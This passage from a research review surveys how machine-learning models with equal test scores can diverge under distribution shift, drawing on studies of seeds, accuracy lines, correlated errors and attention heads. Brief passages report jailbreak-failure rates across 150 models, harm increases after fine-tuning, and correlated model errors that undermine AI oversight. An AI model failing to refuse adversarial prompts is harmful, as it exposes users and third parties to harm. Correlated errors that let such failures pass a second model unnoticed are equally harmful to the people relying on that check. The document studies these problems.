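discrepancy = max_{h in S} (1/n) Σ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The bracketed term is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they agree. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one classifier in S gives a different prediction from h₀, and that classifier can vary from person to person. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change by replacing h₀ with a single classifier from S.

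In one small example, 100 people fall into four groups of 25, and no linear classifier can get all four groups right. Four classifiers each get three groups right and fail on a different one, so each is 75% accurate. Any two of them give different predictions for 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%. The ambiguity is 100%, because everyone's prediction depends on the choice of classifier.

Marx and colleagues used eight real datasets about people in the US criminal justice system. In one, linear classifiers predicted whether each of 5,380 people would be arrested again, and the best one was wrong about 32.7% of them. Among classifiers within one percentage point of that error rate, the ambiguity was 44% and the discrepancy 17%. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets. It also differed between racial groups in a dataset on violent crime, at 72.9% for African-Americans and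 37.2% for white people.

These disagreements exist before any shift, and a shift can turn them into a gap in scores. The classifier that disagreed most with the best one had an error rate of 33.6%, and the two disagreed about 16.8% of people. Given their error rates, only the best classifier was right for roughly 8.9% of people, and only its rival was right for about 7.9%. If people like those whom only the rival classified correctly became more common, the rival could become more accurate than the best classifier.

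Accuracy limits the discrepancy. When there are only two possible answers, two classifiers can disagree about someone only if one of them is wrong, so the discrepancy can't exceed twice the lowest error rate plus ε. Here that limit is 66%, nearly four times the discrepancy that Marx and colleagues found. Linear classifiers can't reach most of the range this limit allows, just as real objects can't reach most of the theoretical mismatch bodies for colours.

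They also tried a method that needs less computation and is closer to retraining. They fitted 1,100 ordinary classifiers with different settings and measured the disagreement among those that were nearly as accurate as the best. This method estimated an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, far below the true values. Retraining with a handful of seeds can therefore prove that models can disagree, but it can't rule out a larger disagreement. D'Amour and colleagues likewise expect their method to understate the problem.

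### Why more data of the same kind may not help

*Position* (McCormick, 2026) uses Gregor Mendel's pea plants to show why a larger dataset may not settle which rule is right. When Mendel crossed hybrid plants that had round, yellow peas with each other, their offspring had round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1. Mendel's laws of inheritance predict this ratio. So does a rule that ignores the parents and flips two weighted coins, making the peas round with probability 3/4 and yellow with probability 3/4. No number of further plants from the same cross could distinguish the two explanations. But if the hybrids are crossed with wrinkled green plants, Mendel's laws predict equal numbers of all four types, while the coin rule still predicts 9:3:3:1.

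McCormick trained 60 small neural networks on simulated offspring from the first cross, then tested them on a cross between a round yellow plant and a wrinkled green one. Each network gave four probabilities, one for each type of pea. Among the networks with nearly the best ordinary scores, the probabilities differed from the group's average by a total of 0.095, or about 2.4 percentage points per type. Adding data from other crosses, labelled by type, reduced the total to 0.029. This drop is unsurprising because the new data included the tested cross. Even the original spread was small compared with those on HANS.

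The argument about inheritance does not depend on the size of that spread. McCormick distinguishes this argument from underspecification because even a perfect predictor of the first cross would not show how the peas inherit their traits, just as looking longer at two metameric fabrics under the same lamp would not show which dyes they contain.

### Does the spread persist in larger language models?

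Most of these models are small and old by current standards. Newer studies of language models suggest that larger ones agree more on ordinary text. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models first became more alike during training, then diverged sharply. The larger ones slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. Agreement was less reliable on rare tokens than on common ones, so a shift towards unusual vocabulary would presumably reveal more differences. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found language modelling largely stable, with some exceptions.

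Stress tests are less reassuring. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how often each of 150 models, all with 1 billion parameters, failed to refuse each of about 3,200 adversarial prompts. Failure rates across the prompts had a correlation of 0.984 between models that came from the same pre-training run and differed only in the seed of their later safety training. The correlation was 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same data, and only slightly lower, at 0.779, when the data also differed.

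Which prompts a model fails on therefore depends heavily on its pre-training run. When Chang and colleagues repeated a run with the same seed on different hardware, the new model was barely more similar to the original than a model trained with a new seed. The overall failure rate depended more on the data, which accounted for an estimated 49% of its variance, than on the pre-training run, which accounted for 32%. Two models can thus have similar failure rates and still fail on different prompts. However, the researchers did not select models for equal scores on an ordinary test, so their results do not show how much the failures of models with equal scores differ.

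Model size made little difference to the gap between the correlations for shared and separate runs over the range tested. The gap was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion.

Fine-tuning also adds variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made every model tested more harmful, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, five copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in their seed had harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. All five scored high, and the differences between them were small by comparison.

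Training can also make one behaviour consistent across seeds while another varies widely. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek using three seeds. All three copies reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length (132 to 152 words on average), but the share of responses missing the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Accuracy varied so much between seeds that the researchers had to abandon five conclusions they had already written down.

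The spread between seeds therefore persists in language models with up to about 1 billion parameters. Larger models seem to agree more on ordinary inputs, but not reliably in stress tests. BiT's copies varied less than those of ResNet-50 on pixelated images and more on images with altered contrast. None of these studies repeated the pre-training of a language model with more than about 1 billion parameters, and today's leading models are far larger. Whether two complete training runs of such a model would differ as much is unknown.

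## When do models with equal scores stay equal?

Researchers built most of the stress tests in the previous section to expose particular weaknesses. When new inputs instead come from another place, year or photo collection, a model's original test score often predicts its new score well, and models with equal original scores tend to score similarly on the new inputs.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test images against its accuracy after a distribution shift. For many shifts the points lay close to a straight line, a pattern they called accuracy on the line.

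The scores fall closest to a straight line after a probit transformation, written Φ⁻¹, which turns an accuracy into a position on a bell curve. It maps 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 97.7% to about 2. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the transformed new scores that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories.

| Ordinary images | New images | Models | R² |
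|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, collected in much the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same categories from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, collected in much the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
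| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, pre-trained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted such a line for CIFAR-10.1, another recollected version of CIFAR-10:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = 0.842 × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) − 0.216

By this formula, a model with an ordinary accuracy of 90% should get about 81% of the new images right, and one with 95% about 88%. Two models at 90% should therefore both lose about nine points. In the earlier covariance formula, this means the shift is nearly uncorrelated with the differences between the two models.

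In tests on several of these shifts, Miller and colleagues found that changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Pre-training on other data sometimes moved it off the line. For example, ImageNet models that had never trained on CIFAR-10 followed a different line, and their scores dropped less on CIFAR-10.2. An ImageNet model and a CIFAR-10 model with the same score on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test would therefore score differently on CIFAR-10.2.

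### How far apart equal models can be on a good line

Even when R² is high, models with equal test scores can differ somewhat under new conditions, because R² measures scatter relative to the spread of all the models. Suppose accuracies under the new conditions centre on 80%, with about two-thirds of the models between 63% and 91%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.5 on the transformed scale. With an R² of 0.995, models near the centre would still scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

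D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50 varied more than that on pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Scatter of that size in a similarly varied collection of models would still allow an R² of about 0.97, so the two findings are compatible. The line predicts the difference between a weak model and a strong one well, but it is much worse at predicting the difference between two copies of the same model.

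### Where the line fails

The clearest failure was in detecting tumours on tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored between about 50%, which is no better than guessing, and 95% on the new slides. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model type's scores over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images, reduced the spread but did not eliminate it. Part of the spread may come from the test, because images from the same slide are so similar that the test has fewer independent examples than images.

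The pattern also broke down when Miller and colleagues added random noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 images. R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise varied in the same way as the images, so that it was strongest in the directions in which real images vary most.

They had predicted this from a simple mathematical model. It has two classes of points in d dimensions, each forming a round cloud. The shift rescales the distance between the clouds by a factor α and their width by a factor γ, and also moves their centres in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

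Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

The error in this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, because in many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction that matters to a given classifier. Models with equal scores then keep equal scores. This result fails if someone who knows the models chooses the direction, or if the clouds are stretched and the noise is round, as with the CIFAR-10 images.

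### Agreement on the line

Checking whether accuracy is on the line requires correct answers for the new inputs, which are often expensive to get. Baek and colleagues found a way to check without them. They measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer, first on ordinary inputs and then on new ones. Wherever accuracy was on a line, agreement was too, with almost the same slope and intercept. Agreement also scattered where accuracy did. For the tumour slides, R² was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement.

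Researchers can estimate a network's new accuracy by fitting a line to the agreements and applying that line to the network's ordinary accuracy. For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with an ordinary accuracy of 90%, it predicts a new accuracy of 81.4%, while the accuracy line predicts 80.6%. A refined version also uses each network's own agreement with the others. Its average error was at most 2.1 percentage points on seven of the eight shifts with a strong linear pattern, and 3.9 points on the eighth, CIFAR-10.2. The average error was about 5 points for the tumour slides and the wildlife cameras.

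This helps someone choosing between models with equal scores. The scores will probably stay close if the agreements lie close to a line, and are more likely to diverge if the agreements scatter. But why the two lines match has not been fully explained, and Baek and colleagues found the match only for neural networks. The method would also overestimate accuracy if a shift led networks to give the same wrong answers more often, because that raises agreement without raising accuracy.

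*ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting accuracy after a shift, found that current methods fail when the shift changes the mix of subgroups and the training data contains a strong spurious correlation. A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps on the ordinary test but not elsewhere, like the positions of the stars and moons. Models that have learned different rules are most likely to differ in accuracy after shifts of this kind.

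### Subsets on which better models do worse

An average over all the new data can hide groups for which the pattern reverses. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such groups with a method they call OODSelect. For each task they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded which new examples each model got right.

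OODSelect then looks for a subset of S examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the method gives each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to minimise

corr(ordinary accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − Σ sⱼ)²

Both accuracies are on the probit scale. The second term is a penalty that keeps the total weight close to S. The table shows the largest subsets for which Salaudeen and colleagues report a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

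| Task | Size of subset | Share of new data | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-rays | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic comments | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Objects in photographs | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
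| Objects in sketches | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, draws on these shares in MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* when she says that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The paper rounds the share for X-rays to 75%. The percentages are the sizes of subsets on which the correlation across models is at most −0.3. A correlation of −0.3 is a weak tendency for better models to do worse, and it does not imply that the best model is the worst. For the sketches and hospital 5, the rank correlation is positive, so a few extreme models probably produced the negative correlation.

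Smaller subsets provide stronger evidence. On 30,000 of the X-rays (42%), both correlations were −0.99, so the models' order was almost completely reversed.

Models that score higher in testing can also score higher on new data overall, yet do worse on most of it. Suppose the model that did better in testing is 1 point less accurate than another on 77% of the X-rays and 10 points more accurate on the other 23%. Its overall accuracy is then 1.5 points higher. Anyone who looks only at the average will miss that it is a slightly worse choice for most patients.

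A correlation of −0.99 means that the points lie close to a downward-sloping line, so two models with the same ordinary accuracy should still do about equally well on that subset. OODSelect is therefore stronger evidence against the assumption that the better model stays better than against the assumption that equal models stay equal. Equal models can differ widely only where the points scatter widely around the line, whatever its slope.

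### Could the reversed subsets be artefacts?

OODSelect uses the models' results to choose the examples, so it could produce a reversal by chance. Among thousands of examples, the weaker models will happen to do better on some, and collecting those produces a negative correlation. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to choose the subset, 20% to tune the method and the remaining 20% to measure the final correlation. The reversal persisted in models that played no part in the selection, so chance errors by individual models cannot explain it.

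Models of similar design might share accidental errors, so the researchers also selected subsets using some families of networks and tested them with others. The reversal became weaker but did not disappear. Random subsets of the same size still showed the positive correlation found in the full data. Selected subsets of different sizes also overlapped more than expected by chance.

The OODSelect study did not hold out examples in the same way. Its correlations describe the same images that OODSelect chose, and nobody has shown that a new patient's X-ray can be assigned to the reversed group in advance. The groups have some recognisable content. One category of pleural condition (affecting the lining of the lungs) applied to 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set. This difference is real but far too small to identify the group.

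Wrong or inconsistent labels are another possible cause. If a label is wrong, a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues argue against this explanation because the examples that models most often got wrong had correlations near zero. This check is weak, because when nearly every model fails on an example, there is little variation to correlate with anything. The X-ray collections used for training also followed different annotation guidelines, and the new hospital's may differ again. Some of the reversal could therefore come from a change in what counts as the right answer rather than from a misleading feature.

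The reversal also depends on how the models were trained. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text, had correlations between 0.62 and 1.00 on the selected subsets without training for these tasks. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that this does not show robustness, because such models may have seen all of the data before or none of it.

### Lines for language models

Training data matters for language models too. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) plots loss on general text against average loss on nine question-answering tests for more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are versions of models saved during training. Checkpoints trained on the same data followed nearly the same curve, even when one was a transformer and the other a Mamba model, which has a very different architecture. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially.

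Two models that learned from the same data and have equal losses on general text should therefore have similar average results elsewhere. Equal losses are a much weaker reason to expect this when the models learned from different data. Models with similar averages can still fail differently, as Chang and colleagues' models did on adversarial prompts.

Fine-tuned copies of a model can also score differently on particular tests. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo2 three times on 128 examples of the task that McCoy and colleagues used, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy across the three runs was 98.0% with a spread of ±0.1 points on the ordinary test, and 84.1% with a spread of ±5.1 points on a different collection of sentence pairs. Three runs give only a rough estimate of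 the spread, but they suggest that these differences can still occur in fairly large models.

Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether doing unexpectedly well under one shift predicts doing well under another. They tracked models during fine-tuning, removed the part of each score on a shifted test that the ordinary score could predict, and correlated the remainders between pairs of shifted tests. Some correlations were positive and others negative, and the sign for the same pair of tests could differ between models. So a model that does better than others with the same ordinary score under one shift may do worse than them under another.

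### Do better models make the same mistakes?

Two models often give the same answer even when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 language models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more often. The paper's regression predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong option about 74% of the time when both are wrong.

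Raw agreement also rises with accuracy simply because both models are right more often. To correct for this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Suppose two models agree on 94% of four-option questions. If each is 60% accurate, chance agreement is 41% and CAPA is 0.90. If each is 90% accurate, chance agreement is 81% and CAPA is only 0.68. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities increased, even when measured with CAPA, which adjusts for chance agreement.

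This does not prove that the models have become more alike in how they work, because strong models fail mainly on hard questions, and a hard question often has one especially tempting wrong answer or an error in the answer key. CAPA calculates chance agreement as if all wrong options were equally attractive. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead uses other models to estimate how often wrong answers to the same question coincide.

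More recent papers also find that models from different companies share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested leading models as judges of other models' answers. The errors of judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models. That figure is harder to interpret because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

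### Failing together instead of coming apart

Shared errors make splits rarer without making the models safer. Suppose two models are each 90% accurate. Both get the same 9% of inputs wrong, and each gets a further 1% wrong that the other gets right. If the inputs that both get wrong grow to 40% of the total and the other groups shrink in proportion, both models fall to about 59% accuracy. Their scores still match, so a test that looked only for differences between them would not detect the drop.

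Now suppose the two models' errors are independent, so that both get the same 1% of inputs wrong and each alone gets another 9% wrong. If the inputs that only the first model gets wrong grow to 40% of the total, its accuracy also falls to about 59%, but the second model's rises to about 93%. This large gap is also a chance to avoid the failure, either by choosing the second model or by noticing that the two disagree.

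Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often the whole group fails together. For example, three models might answer four equally common types of question. In one case, all three fail on the first type, and each fails alone on a different one of the others. In another case, none fails on the first type, and a different pair fails on each of the others. In both cases, every model is wrong half the time and every pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, so the correlations are all zero. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

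In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured this joint failure rate for 67 models from 21 providers. All the models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. With so few such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Joint failure can also be rare where shared mistakes are common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, but at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions.

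### Do their representations converge too?

Models might make similar mistakes because their internals are similar. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that more capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in architecture or training data. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that much of the evidence for this came from how researchers measured similarity, since wider and deeper networks can score higher by chance. Correcting for this largely removed the apparent convergence in overall structure, but the same inputs still tended to be close neighbours across models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the distances between those neighbours were not similarly consistent.

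Having the same neighbours for each image might help explain why models confuse the same things, but it does not ensure that they will respond alike to a shift. Two networks can place a photograph of a cow on a beach next to the same pictures, yet one may label it "cow" and the other "whale".

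## Can a model's internals foretell how it will behave under shift?

Two networks can give the same answer to every ordinary input but compute it differently, and the difference may be visible in their activations before they are given any unfamiliar input. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks on a task that two different rules solve equally well, and looked for signs of such differences.

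### Counting brackets or nesting them

Each input is a string of brackets, and the network labels it true or false. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j of a string's n characters, the rules are:

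- Counting: o(n) = c(n)
- Nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

The training data contained about 200,000 different strings. Half satisfied both rules, like `(())`, and half satisfied neither, like `((()`. The string `())(` satisfies the counting rule because it has two brackets of each kind, but it breaks the nesting rule because its second closing bracket has no earlier opening bracket to match. The training data contained no strings of this kind, and the shifted test consisted of 1,000 of them. The correct label for all of them is false, so a network that follows the nesting rule scores 100% and one that only counts brackets scores 0%.

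Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers with one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. The networks also differed in random seed and in weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. All 270 got at least 99% of ordinary strings right. On the shifted test, 66 scored exactly 0% and 28 scored 90% or more. In the most extreme case, two networks that differed only in random seed scored more than 90 percentage points apart on the shifted test.

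When the researchers plotted the networks so that those with similar outputs lay close together, they saw a counting cluster, a nesting cluster and a small third cluster. They take this as evidence that a network either follows a rule or doesn't. But of the 180 networks with two or three layers, 28 scored at least 90% and about 22 scored close to zero, so roughly 130 followed neither rule consistently.

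The third cluster consisted of 18 one-layer networks that labelled a shifted string true if it began with an opening bracket. On ordinary strings, this rule would label every true string correctly but only half of the false ones, scoring 75%. The networks scored at least 99% on ordinary strings, so they must have been doing something else there. Li and colleagues suggest that the first-bracket rule is left over from early in training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on ordinary strings. All 18 were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove parts a network no longer needs. If this explanation is right, it complicates any forecast from internals, because the computation that produces a network's ordinary answers may not be the one that produces its answers after a shift.

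### Attention heads that predict the nesting rule

An attention head is a part of a transformer that collects information from earlier positions in the input, weighting some more than others. These networks produce their label at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined how each head divided its attention there. They called a position a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to and including that position. In `())(`, only the third position is a violation.

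A head counts as hierarchical if its attention separates the violations from the other positions on at least 80% of the strings that contain both. To separate them, it must give every violation at least some threshold amount of attention and every other position less, or the other way round. The researchers applied this definition to ordinary strings alone and then checked whether it predicted behaviour on the shifted ones.

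Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with at least one hierarchical head labelled most of the shifted strings as the nesting rule requires. The absence of such a head was less informative, since 32% of the networks that labelled most of the strings this way had none. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a transformer can check nesting while spreading its attention almost evenly, so some networks may do so without a visible attention pattern.

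Li and colleagues also compared three ways to predict whether a network they had set aside belonged to the nesting cluster. The first checked whether the network had a hierarchical head. The second used five simple statistics of attention on ordinary strings, such as the largest weight a head gave to any position, and did not depend on the definition of a violation. The third ignored internals and used only the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

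| Predictor | Familiar training settings | Unfamiliar training setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the first column, the researchers fitted the predictors to 150 randomly chosen networks and tested them on the other 120. The training settings alone did best, so someone who knew them would have gained little from examining the networks' internals. The hierarchical heads' score of 0.85 comes partly from easy cases, because no one-layer network had such a head or followed the nesting rule.

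The second column comes closer to comparing matched models. Each of its test groups contained 30 networks with the same depth and weight decay, differing only in seed and number of heads. The training settings could hardly distinguish these networks, but ranking them by their hierarchical heads still put about three pairs in four in the correct order. That is well above chance, though too unreliable for choosing between two particular networks when much depends on the choice.

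### What happens without the heads

If a network used its hierarchical heads to check nesting, disabling them should make it worse at checking it. Li and colleagues made every head in a network spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions, which erases any pattern in the attention but leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

Violation-detecting heads consistently give more attention to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only when the whole string has more closing brackets than opening ones, and otherwise give more attention to the other positions. Networks with either kind of head tended to follow the nesting rule, but disabling attention lowered the scores under shift of networks with violation-detecting heads and raised those of networks with sign-matching heads. The presence of a sign-matching head therefore predicts that a network will follow the nesting rule, even though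 the head interferes with the rule. Disabling one head at a time had effects in the same directions, though they were generally weaker.

Li and colleagues had to classify the heads by their behaviour on the shifted strings to find this reversal, so someone with only ordinary data could not have discovered it. When they classified the heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, disabling attention tended to lower the shifted score for both kinds. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings switched to favouring violations on the shifted ones.

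Disabling attention lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.6% on average. The effects on ordinary and shifted accuracy were only weakly correlated (ρ = 0.24), perhaps partly because the ordinary scores changed so little. A part of a network that can be disabled without changing the ordinary score may therefore still strongly affect accuracy after a shift. Li and colleagues suspect that networks contain backup mechanisms that make up for the loss on ordinary strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

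A sign inside a model can help predict its behaviour without causing it. The researchers compare their method to genetics studies that link red hair to a person's tolerance of painkillers. But such a link may not hold outside the population in which it was found. If a new training method produced sign-matching heads in networks that count, those heads would no longer predict nesting, and ordinary test scores would not reveal the change.

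### The same test with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 larger transformers, each with about 19 million parameters, that turn English statements into questions. The networks differed essentially only in their random seeds. Two rules fit the training sentences. One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary, but in training these two auxiliaries were always the same word. All 79 networks got every ordinary test sentence right.

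The rules turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into different questions. Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first one gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The networks again formed two clusters, one for each rule.

The researchers looked in the first three layers for heads that gave more than a fifth of their attention to the main clause's auxiliary on at least 80% of ordinary sentences. They found at least one in 59 of the 79 networks. Of those 59, 76% mostly used the main-clause rule on the shifted sentences, and they made up 85% of all the networks that mostly used it. That works out to about 45 of the 59 networks with such a head, compared with about 8 of the 20 without one. Since two-thirds of all the networks used the rule, finding such a head raises the estimated chance that a network uses it only from 67% to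 76%, while not finding one lowers it to 40%.

On networks set aside for testing, the heads ranked pairs correctly 76% of the time, about as often as for brackets with an unfamiliar training setting. Disabling the heads changed the average score under shift by less than one point and left ordinary accuracy at 100%. The reversal found with brackets did not recur, but here too a head could predict the rule even if the network did not depend on that head.

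### Comparing the internals of two models

To look for hierarchical heads, researchers must already suspect a particular rule. Other methods compare two models directly, without specifying the rule either one follows.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT, which had similar ordinary scores but very different ones on HANS, the test for shortcuts. For each pair of copies A and B, Juneja and colleagues mixed the weights θ in varying proportions:

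θ(α) = α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B

As α rises from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from B to A. The researchers measured its loss on ordinary sentences in steps of 0.1. If the loss stays low throughout, the copies are in the same basin, and if it rises in between, a barrier separates them. This comparison is reasonable for copies that started from the same pre-trained weights. Networks trained from scratch could have a barrier between them just because their hidden units are in a different order.

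The copies fell into clusters of 88 and 12. On sentences that defeat the shared-words shortcut, such as those with a swapped subject and object, the larger cluster averaged 30.1% and the smaller one 9.6%. The best copy in the smaller cluster scored about 16%. How sharply the loss rises around a network's weights, another measure that researchers have often linked to good generalisation, was a poor predictor.

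However, a copy's cluster accounts for only about 29% of the variance in scores on those sentences, based on the reported averages and spreads. Within the larger cluster, the scores still had a standard deviation of 11 points.

The clusters also differed slightly on the ordinary test, where the larger one averaged 84.4% and the smaller one 83.9%. Individual copies varied so little that this gap amounts to 2.5 standard deviations, compared with 1.9 for the gap on the sentences that defeat the shortcut. On a second task, detecting duplicate questions, the clusters differed by 7 standard deviations on the ordinary test and 2.4 on the shifted one. The barriers may therefore partly reflect small differences in performance on the ordinary test.

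Juneja and colleagues reply that the clusters differ in kind and not just in quality. Which cluster does better depends on the shift, since the smaller one tended to do better on sentences where another shortcut fails, that of assuming that a sentence implies every clause it contains. A model using this shortcut would treat "If the doctor slept, the lawyer left" as implying that the doctor slept.

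The method did not work for RoBERTa, a model with the same architecture as BERT but longer pre-training. Its fine-tuned copies had barriers of similar height but no clear clusters, and they did much better on sentences where the shared-words shortcut gives the wrong answer. A barrier between two models is therefore weak evidence on its own that they will behave differently when conditions change.

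Activations offer another basis for comparison. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether standard measures of distance between two networks' activations track differences in their shifted scores. One measure, the Procrustes distance, records the activations of a layer in each network on the same inputs, as matrices A and B. It then rotates or reflects A to bring it as close as possible to B, and takes what is left over:

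d(A, B) = min ‖B − RA‖²

Here the minimum is over all rotations and reflections R. The researchers also tested CKA, which depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, and PWCCA, which finds combinations of units in one network that vary together with combinations in the other.

For each shifted test, the network with the best score served as the reference. Rank correlation then measured how closely the other networks' distances from it tracked their gaps in score. The distances were computed from activations on ordinary inputs, and the figures are averages over layers.

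| Networks | Shifted test | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 BERT copies, one pre-training run | HANS, shared words | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 100 smaller BERT copies, ten pre-training runs | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| The same 100 copies | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 100 image classifiers | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The correlations for HANS show that ordinary activations can contain information about how models will diverge under shift. In the other cases, these measures detected little such information. Ding and colleagues suggest that this may be because the shifted scores varied less than on HANS, or because differences in pre-training made the comparison harder.

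Even the correlations for HANS overstate how well a forecaster could do, because the researchers chose the reference by its score on the shifted test. Without that score, a forecaster could calculate the distance between two networks but would not know which was better.

*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for such measures, distinguishes this kind of test from one that checks whether a measure can separate groups of networks that researchers built to differ. Sun and Toneva ran a test of the second kind in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). They hand-coded six transformers to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list first, and two used counting to look for duplicates. For each transformer, the researchers generated 100 variants that used the same method as the original and were at least 96%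 accurate.

Their procedure tests whether a variant's activations are closer to those of its own original than to those of another model. If the two models use the same method, the variant should not be consistently closer to either. On a scale where 1 means that the procedure could not tell two models apart, pairs using different sorting methods averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting model and a counting model averaged 0.01. The procedure therefore detected a difference in method that accuracy did not show. But sorting and counting are both correct ways to do the task, so models that use them need not behave differently when conditions change.

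### Measuring one model at a time

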